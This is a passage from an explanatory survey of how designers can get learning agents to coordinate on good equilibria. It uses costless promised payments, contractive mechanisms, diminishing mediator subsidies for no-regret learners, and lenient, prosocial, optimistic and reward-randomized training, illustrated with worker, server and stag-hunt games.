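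Trial-and-error learners have no way to make an agreement, and at a bonus of 2.2 they will rarely find the better equilibrium unless most of them start out working. Giving them a message channel would not be enough, because they would also have to learn to send and use meaningful messages. Agents built on language models start with a shared language and could propose a plan, but training can make their messages empty, as Zhang and colleagues found with their reasoning agent. A designer who relies on talk should therefore test whether the agents coordinate, including after further training.

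### Promises that cost nothing if everyone complies

A designer who can see what each agent does can use the cheapest fix. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game, fine anyone or forbid anything, but can promise extra payments that depend on what the players do. The *k* in the title is the amount the outsider ends up paying.

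In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half of that server's amount. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one.

| | Second agent: fast | Second agent: slow |
|---|---|---|
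| **First agent: fast** | 3 **+ 10**, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First agent: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 **+ 10** |

Choosing the fast server is now the dominant strategy for the first agent, and choosing the slow server is dominant for the second. They end up on different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

The general price of making a combination of actions *z* dominant is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ max [*Uᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *Uᵢ*(*zᵢ*, *z*₋ᵢ)],

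where *Uᵢ* is agent *i*'s reward, *z*₋ᵢ is what the others do in *z*, and the maximum is over all the agent's actions *xᵢ*. Each term is the most that agent *i* could gain by deviating alone. Promises for any other combination are free, because that combination won't occur, so the outsider only has to cover the temptation to deviate from *z* itself. In a Nash equilibrium there is no such temptation. Monderer and Tennenholtz conclude that an outsider can implement a combination at zero cost if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

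In the two-worker example with a bonus of 2.2, a worker whose partner shirks gets 0.10 by working and 0.55 by shirking. If the firm promises just over 0.45 extra to anyone who works while the partner shirks, working becomes strictly dominant. The firm still pays only 4.4 when both work.

A slightly larger promise also works for learners. With a promise of 0.55, working pays at least 0.10 more than shirking, whatever the partner does. A bonus of 4.4 each with no promise gives the same minimum margin, so the earlier limit of 10% shirking over 10,000 rounds still applies. The firm pays about half as much, though it does make some of the promised payments while the agents learn. At most 2,000 rounds can have exactly one worker, so these payments total at most 1,100, or 0.11 per round.

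The advantage is even greater in larger teams. A worker who works while nine others shirk needs a promise of just under 1, roughly the cost of the effort, whereas a bonus for success would have to exceed 1,024 to have the same effect.

Monderer and Tennenholtz require that the outsider observe each agent's action and that the agents believe the outsider will pay. The original firm does not meet the first requirement, because it sees only whether the project succeeds. If it could see effort, it could drop the bonus and pay each worker just over 1 for working, a total of just over 2. The promise is therefore most useful to someone who can observe behaviour but has to accept an existing reward scheme, such as a network manager who cannot rewrite the protocols.

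Learners have to receive the promised payment, but they don't need to believe the promise. An agent that works alone and receives the extra 0.55 learns from it. If the designer announces a payment but never makes it, a learner that responds only to its rewards will behave as if there were no promise. The next section covers temporary payments that guide learning.

Large promises can also give agents a reason to cheat the outsider. In the server example, the agents together get 10 by complying but 16 if they both choose the fast server and collect the promised 10. Both will do better by cheating if they can share the money. The outsider could avoid this by promising less. Promises of just over 1 to the first agent and just over 4 to the second are enough to make compliance dominant, and no staged deviation then earns the pair more than about 8.

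Finding the right promises is easy when the outsider wants one particular combination of actions. If the outsider would accept any of several combinations, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases.

### Rules designed so that learning converges

Another approach lets agents' best actions depend on one another but controls how strongly. In a supermodular mechanism, for example, the rules make each agent want to raise its own message when the others raise theirs. By Milgrom and Roberts's result, adaptive learners then end up between the lowest and highest equilibria. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) lists several experiments, including Chen and Gazzale (2004), in which people reached equilibrium faster in supermodular games than in other games.

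Faster convergence is useful only if agents converge to the right equilibrium. The two-worker project is supermodular, and so is the minimum-effort game of Van Huyck and colleagues, where most people in large groups ended up at the worst equilibrium. A designer who relies on supermodularity must also make sure that there is only one equilibrium, or that all of them are acceptable.

Healy and Mathevet (2012) use a stronger property, contraction. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018) explain this property and build on it in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*. In a contractive game, a change in the others' messages always leads to a smaller change in an agent's best reply. Suppose two agents each announce a number. Each has a target of 10 plus half the other's number and pays a fine equal to the square of its distance from that target. The only equilibrium is for both to announce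 20. If both start at 100, their best replies are 60, then 40, then 30. Their distance from equilibrium halves each round, falling from 80 to less than 0.1 after ten rounds. If the target were 10 plus one and a half times the other's number, their distance from equilibrium would grow by half each round.

Neither agent has a dominant announcement here, because the target depends on the other's number. The equilibrium is still unique, and agents are guaranteed to reach it from any starting point if they belong to a broad class of learners that play best replies to what they have seen. This class includes learners that respond only to the last round and those that use fictitious play. The two workers' replies are not contractive, because at a bonus of 3, a small change in the partner's behaviour around the one-third tipping point switches the best reply from never working to always working.

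Sinha and Anastasopoulos apply the idea to agents who must share a resource but can communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent states its own demand and keeps estimates of everyone's demands. It pays a fine if an estimate differs from a slightly scaled-down copy of what a neighbour reported. The allocation rule scales the copies back up. With suitable settings, the game is contractive and its only equilibrium gives the best total outcome. The taxes and subsidies add up to zero at that equilibrium, though not necessarily while the agents are still learning.

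To choose the settings, the designer must know limits on how quickly each agent's benefit from an extra unit falls. The agents must also be able to work out their best replies. In a network of ten agents, each message consists of 11 numbers, and an agent that saw only its own reward would have to search for a good message while the others changed theirs. The convergence theorem does not cover such agents.

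## Steering learners towards the desired equilibrium

The payment rules in the last section change the reward scheme permanently. A designer may instead keep a cheap scheme, in which the desired behaviour is only one of several equilibria, and intervene while the agents are still learning. The intervention can be a temporary payment or a change to the agents themselves.

### Extra payments that shrink over time

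*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator who watches players repeat a game for *T* rounds and can add to their rewards but not reduce them. The mediator knows the game and has chosen one of its pure equilibria as the target, but knows nothing about how the players learn except a limit on their regret. Steering succeeds if play approaches the target and the average reward added per round falls to zero as *T* grows.

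If the game's rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a small amount *α* to each player who takes the target action when all the others do too, and 1 + *α* when anyone else deviates. Players who take any other action get nothing extra. The additional 1 compensates a player for the others' deviations, much like Monderer and Tennenholtz's costless promises. This compensation alone would make the target action only weakly dominant, and adding *α* makes it strictly dominant.

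Take the two workers with a bonus of exactly 2, where joint work is an equilibrium with almost no basin of attraction.

| | Partner works | Partner shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirking** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Working, no extra payment** | 1 | 0 |
| **Working, with extra payments** | 1 + *α* | 1 + *α* |

Working now beats shirking by at least *α*, so the earlier regret bound applies. If a worker's regret is √*T*, that worker shirks in at most √*T*/*α* rounds. A larger *α* lowers this limit, but the mediator pays *α* in nearly every round. The average payment to each worker is at most *α* + 1/(*α*√*T*), and this bound is smallest when *α* is *T*^(−1/4).

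| Rounds | *α* | Most shirking | Highest average payment per worker | Highest total payment per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 63,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2,000,000 |

Both the shirking and the average payment shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove this rate for every game in which the players act once and simultaneously, provided regret grows no faster than √*T*. The mediator has to see each player's action and keep offering the payments until the last round.

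The average payment can approach zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which studies very large populations, notes that a mediator with any other target has to keep paying. For example, at a bonus of 1.5, a worker whose partner works gets 0.5 by working and 0.75 by shirking, so the mediator would have to pay each worker at least 0.25 in every round to sustain joint work.

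### Why a fixed total budget fails

No fixed total budget, however large, guarantees success. Zhang and colleagues prove this with players who can keep going after the mediator's money runs out. Suppose the budget is 100 and the game has a good and a bad equilibrium. For the first 10,000 rounds, the players follow any equilibrium of the game with the payments included. After that, they play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the payments on offer. When it is not, they choose actions that cost the mediator more than 0.5.

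The mediator can afford fewer than 200 such rounds, after which the players stay in the bad equilibrium permanently. The players still qualify as no-regret learners, because those rounds add less regret than the 200 that the standard allows after 10,000 rounds.

Few real learners would behave like this. In the replicator population with a bonus of 3, working spreads by itself once more than a third of the workers do it. If 10% work at first, a subsidy of 0.275 for each worker who works raises the payoff from working to 0.1 above the payoff from shirking. The firm can lower the subsidy as more people work and stop just after the share passes one third. If one unit of time in the replicator equation is one project, this takes about 15 projects and costs about 0.55 per member of the population in total. The impossibility result applies to a mediator who wants a guarantee against every no-regret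 learner, but a mediator who knows more about the learners may need only a small, temporary subsidy.

### Games in which the mediator sees only what happens

In a game with several moves, a strategy also covers situations that never arise. If the mediator can see complete strategies, a capped payment per round is enough to steer the players, and the *T*^(−1/4) rate still holds. But the mediator usually sees only the players' moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case no single cap works for every game, even if the players have zero regret.

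Their example is a stag hunt with *n* hunters, who choose stag or hare without knowing whether they are alone. In most rounds, one randomly chosen hunter goes out alone and gets 0.5 for choosing hare or nothing for choosing stag. In one round out of *n* + 1, all the hunters go out and choose in turn, starting with a random one. Each gets 1 if they all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. "All choose stag" and "all choose hare" are both equilibria, but each hunter's average reward is twice as high in the first.

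Suppose ten hunters all choose hare. The mediator could pay a lone hunter for choosing stag, but lone hunts are just as common in the good equilibrium, so these payments would never fade. The mediator could instead pay a hunter who chooses stag at the head of the group when the next hunter chooses hare. This never happens in the good equilibrium, so the payments would stop once the hunters got there. But while everyone chooses hare, a given hunter leads the group in only one round in 110, so the payment must be at least 5 to make up for the hares that the hunter gives up when alone, and at least 50 if there are 100 hunters.

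A rule with payments that grow with the number of rounds, *T*, does work. The mediator pays each player *α* if everyone follows the target path. If anyone strays, it pays a larger amount *P* to those who did not. Zhang and colleagues let *P* grow in proportion to *T*^(1/8). The average payment then shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

Payments alone also fail if the target is a mixed equilibrium, because the players can keep moving to a pure one. The mediator can solve this by privately recommending an action to each player. "Follow the recommendation" is then a pure strategy, and the mediator can steer the players towards it with the same payments.

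Zhang and colleagues tested the path-only rule on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a small card game, and on models of smuggling, naval combat and ride-sharing. The players learned without payments for ten rounds before the mediator began steering them towards an equilibrium computed beforehand. In most cases a constant *P* of 8 or less brought them to the exact target, so the growing payments in the theorem may rarely be necessary. Higher payments steered the players faster but cost the mediator more. But all the players used the same standard algorithm, so the tests provide little evidence about the difficult learners the theorem was designed to cover.

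### When the payoffs or the learning rule are unknown

The mediator in these results knows the players' payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show how to discover them. Simply varying the payment for an action until the agent starts to take it may not reveal a no-regret learner's payoffs, because old rewards still affect its behaviour. An agent that has done better than its regret limit requires can also ignore new payments for a long time without exceeding the limit.

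Their method turns the payments into a zero-sum game. The mediator keeps shifting payments between actions to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent learns to raise it. On average, the payments settle at levels that make every action equally good for the agent, so the mediator can infer from them how much the agent prefers one action to another. If shirking is worth 0.25 more to a worker than working, the mediator ends up paying 0.25 more for working. To measure the payoffs ten times as precisely, the mediator needs about 100 times as many rounds.

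This was the first method for steering arbitrary no-regret learners with unknown payoffs, but it covered only games with a single simultaneous move. The harder case, in which players move in sequence and the mediator sees only the path they take, was unsolved until November 2026, when Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) solved it in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. In a single run, their algorithm learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium with recommendations, and steers the players towards it. Average payments shrink roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/8), and the distance from the target in proportion to *T*^(−1/4).

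The algorithm uses about *T*^(3/4) of its *T* rounds for learning, which is 3% when *T* is a million. In each test it offers the agent a payment for one action and counts how often the agent takes that action. The agent has to treat each test as a new situation and learn separately in it, or the results of one test would affect the next. Yorulmaz and Başar say they would like to relax this assumption.

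The guarantee also requires very long runs. For two players with two actions each and 95% confidence, the formula for sequential games requires more than 5 million rounds for the first and coarsest test. The schedule would provide that many learning rounds only after more than 900 million rounds in total. The algorithm also has to consider every combination of complete strategies, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

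Yorulmaz and Başar's experiments show the steering at a smaller scale. In a stag hunt where hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, the players began to follow the algorithm's recommendations after the first few updates. The recommendations were still close to random, so the players first moved towards choosing each action half the time. Both then moved towards stag as the recommendations improved.

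A designer who can't pay the agents has less power to steer them. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) consider a player who tries to steer a no-regret learner only through the player's own moves. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, and show that whatever the player does, some no-regret learner will keep the player from doing well in one of them. Steering becomes possible if the player knows enough about how the learner updates, for example that the learner has only two actions and each update raises its payoff.

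In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study the reverse case, in which the mediator knows the payoffs but not the learning rule. They argue that people rely heavily on recent experience, whereas no-regret learning usually requires careful use of the whole history. Their agents therefore adjust using only their current behaviour and rewards, as replicator learners do.

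The mediator has a finite list of possible learning rules and can simulate each of them, but gets only one run with the real agents. It uses early payments to help identify the agents' rule and bases later ones on what it has found. The aim is for the agents to be at the desired equilibrium when the run ends, which suits a developer who trains agents and then deploys them. The method offers no guarantee if the true rule is not on the list.

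*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) does not need such a list. Its planner changes the incentives slowly while the agents adjust more quickly by an unknown rule. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner learns the agents' preferences from noisy responses while adjusting the incentives. Both methods rely on the agents reaching the equilibrium that the current incentives induce, so they help a planner choose incentives but do not address which of several equilibria the agents will reach.

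### A bonus increase in the laboratory

Economists have tried a similar intervention on people. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) had subjects play the employees of four-employee firms, where output depended on the lowest effort in the firm. A bonus rate determined how much the employees gained when that lowest effort rose. The bonus rate was low at first, and most groups settled on an inefficient outcome, as the large groups in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments had.

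Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus. Coordination improved, but large increases had no more effect than small ones. When they later cut the bonus for groups that had reached a higher effort, behaviour changed little.

The size of the bonus increase may have mattered so little because no bonus tied to the group's lowest effort removes the bad equilibrium. An employee who works harder alone does not raise the lowest effort, so gains nothing at any bonus rate. The group can recover only if its members raise their effort together, and even a small bonus increase gives them all an occasion to try at the same time.

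Agents that learn only from past rewards would not recognise such an occasion, so the size of the bonus matters more for them. Two workers who both always shirk have a reason to change only if the bonus is above 4. But the second finding, that the improvement outlasted the incentive, should carry over to these agents. If the firm pays a bonus of 4.4 until both workers have learned to work and then cuts it to 2.2, each worker still does best to work as long as the partner works at least 82% of the time.

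With this approach, the firm only needs to see whether the project succeeds, whereas the mediator has to see each player's actions. The approach can fail if the agents keep exploring too much. If each agent acts at random in 10% of rounds and shirks in half of those, it works in 95% of rounds and the arrangement holds. If each agent acts at random in 40% of rounds, it works in only 80% and both drift back to shirking.

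### Agents that overlook a partner's mistakes

A developer who trains the agents can change how they learn instead of changing the rewards. In the climbing game, a partner's exploration makes the best action look bad. One early approach to this problem was lenient learning, in which an agent ignores some low rewards on the assumption that its partner's exploration caused them. In 2008, Liviu Panait, Karl Tuyls and Sean Luke analysed a version in which the agent collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the highest.

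In the climbing game, keeping the best of three rewards is enough to make both agents prefer action A at the start. Against a partner that acts at random, both value A at about 6.6, while the best alternative is worth about 5.5 to the row agent and 5.4 to the column agent. If they kept the best of only two rewards, the row agent would still prefer the safe action.

Leniency misleads an agent when low rewards come from chance rather than from a partner's actions. Suppose an action gives a reward of 11, 0 or −30 with equal probability, whatever the partner does. Its average reward is about −6.3, but the lenient agent still values it at 6.6. Developers therefore usually make agents less lenient as training goes on. The optimistic method that solved the climbing game in 2023 brought a related idea to neural networks.

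### Agents that value their partner's reward

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) made agents prosocial by giving weight *w* to the partner's reward and 1 − *w* to the agent's own. For the two workers, this strengthens the incentive to work when the partner shirks, because a worker's effort also raises the partner's chance of a bonus.

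With a bonus of 3, a worker who works alone gets 0.5 and the partner gets 1.5, so the prosocial worker values this outcome at 0.5 + *w*. Joint shirking is worth 0.75 for any *w*. Working is therefore at least as good as shirking, whatever the partner does, once *w* reaches 0.25. For a general bonus *b* between 2 and 4, the required weight is 1 − *b*/4. Weights below this threshold also help because they lower the tipping point.

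| Weight on partner's reward | Tipping point, bonus of 3 | Tipping point, bonus of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 36% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% |

Making only one of two agents prosocial can be enough to reach the desired equilibrium. If that agent learns to work regardless of what its partner does, a selfish partner does best by working too. A developer who controls only one of the agents may therefore increase that agent's own reward by making it prosocial. This requires that the prosocial agent can observe its partner's rewards and that the partner can adapt.

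Peysakhovich and Lerer confirmed the effect with policy-gradient learners, which adjust their action probabilities to increase their reward. They also tested neural networks on three grid games. In one, agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that tried the stag alone was penalised. Prosocial rewards helped pairs coordinate, even when only one agent had them.

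The theorem applies only when an agent who takes the risky action alone bears the loss and its partner does at least as well as when both play safe. In other games, prosocial agents may harm themselves for no benefit. They also pursue the agents' interests, which may differ from the designer's. In Glover's comparative scheme with a bonus of 10, a manager who shirks gives a working colleague a better chance of the bonus. Two managers who weight both rewards equally would therefore abandon the intended equilibrium and both shirk.

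### Training in altered games

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, treat reward sharing as one of many ways to alter a game during training. They train separate pairs of agents on many random variations of the rewards, then test each pair in the original game. They keep the best pair and, if necessary, train it further with the original rewards. This works because a good equilibrium that is hard to find in the original game may be easy to find in a variation, and agents that start close to it can then stay there under the original rewards.

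Tang and colleagues first show how rarely ordinary training succeeds. In a stag hunt, two agents each get 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that agent gets *c* and the other gets 3. The table gives the highest possible chance that policy-gradient learners with random starting probabilities reach the stag equilibrium.

| Reward for hunting stag alone (*c*) | Highest chance of reaching the stag equilibrium | Highest chance in at least one of ten attempts |
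|---|---|---|
| −10 | 16% | 82% |
| −100 | 2% | 18% |

Ten random variations of the rewards give at least a 99.4% chance of finding the stag equilibrium in any game of this form. The advantage over restarting with new agents is therefore greatest when the penalty for a failed attempt is large. Tang and colleagues report that their method also found cooperative strategies in two grid games and the online game Agar.io. They report that ordinary policy-gradient training did not, even with advanced exploration methods, and that reward sharing was insufficient in such complex games.

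The developer must control all the agents during training and be able to change their rewards and recognise the desired equilibrium. The search also becomes difficult if the reward has many separate components. After training, the agents may still fail with a new partner that has learned the safe strategy.

### Agents that expect the best from their partner

Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht introduced in 2022, trains each agent as if the others would choose whatever is best for that agent. With a bonus of 3, a worker assumes that its partner will work, because that benefits the worker whether it works or shirks. Under that assumption, the worker earns 2 by working and 1.5 by shirking, so it learns to work. The partner learns the same way, so both agents' assumptions turn out to be correct.

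The method is for games in which all the agents agree on the best outcome. In Qu and colleagues' free-riding game, where one worker is enough, each agent would expect the other to work, so both would rest and earn nothing. The method also needs values for combinations of everyone's actions during training, and ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations.

To remedy free-riding, Qu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and prepare each agent for changes in its partner's behaviour. But an agent that guards against its partner's failures can also become too cautious to try for an outcome that depends on both agents.
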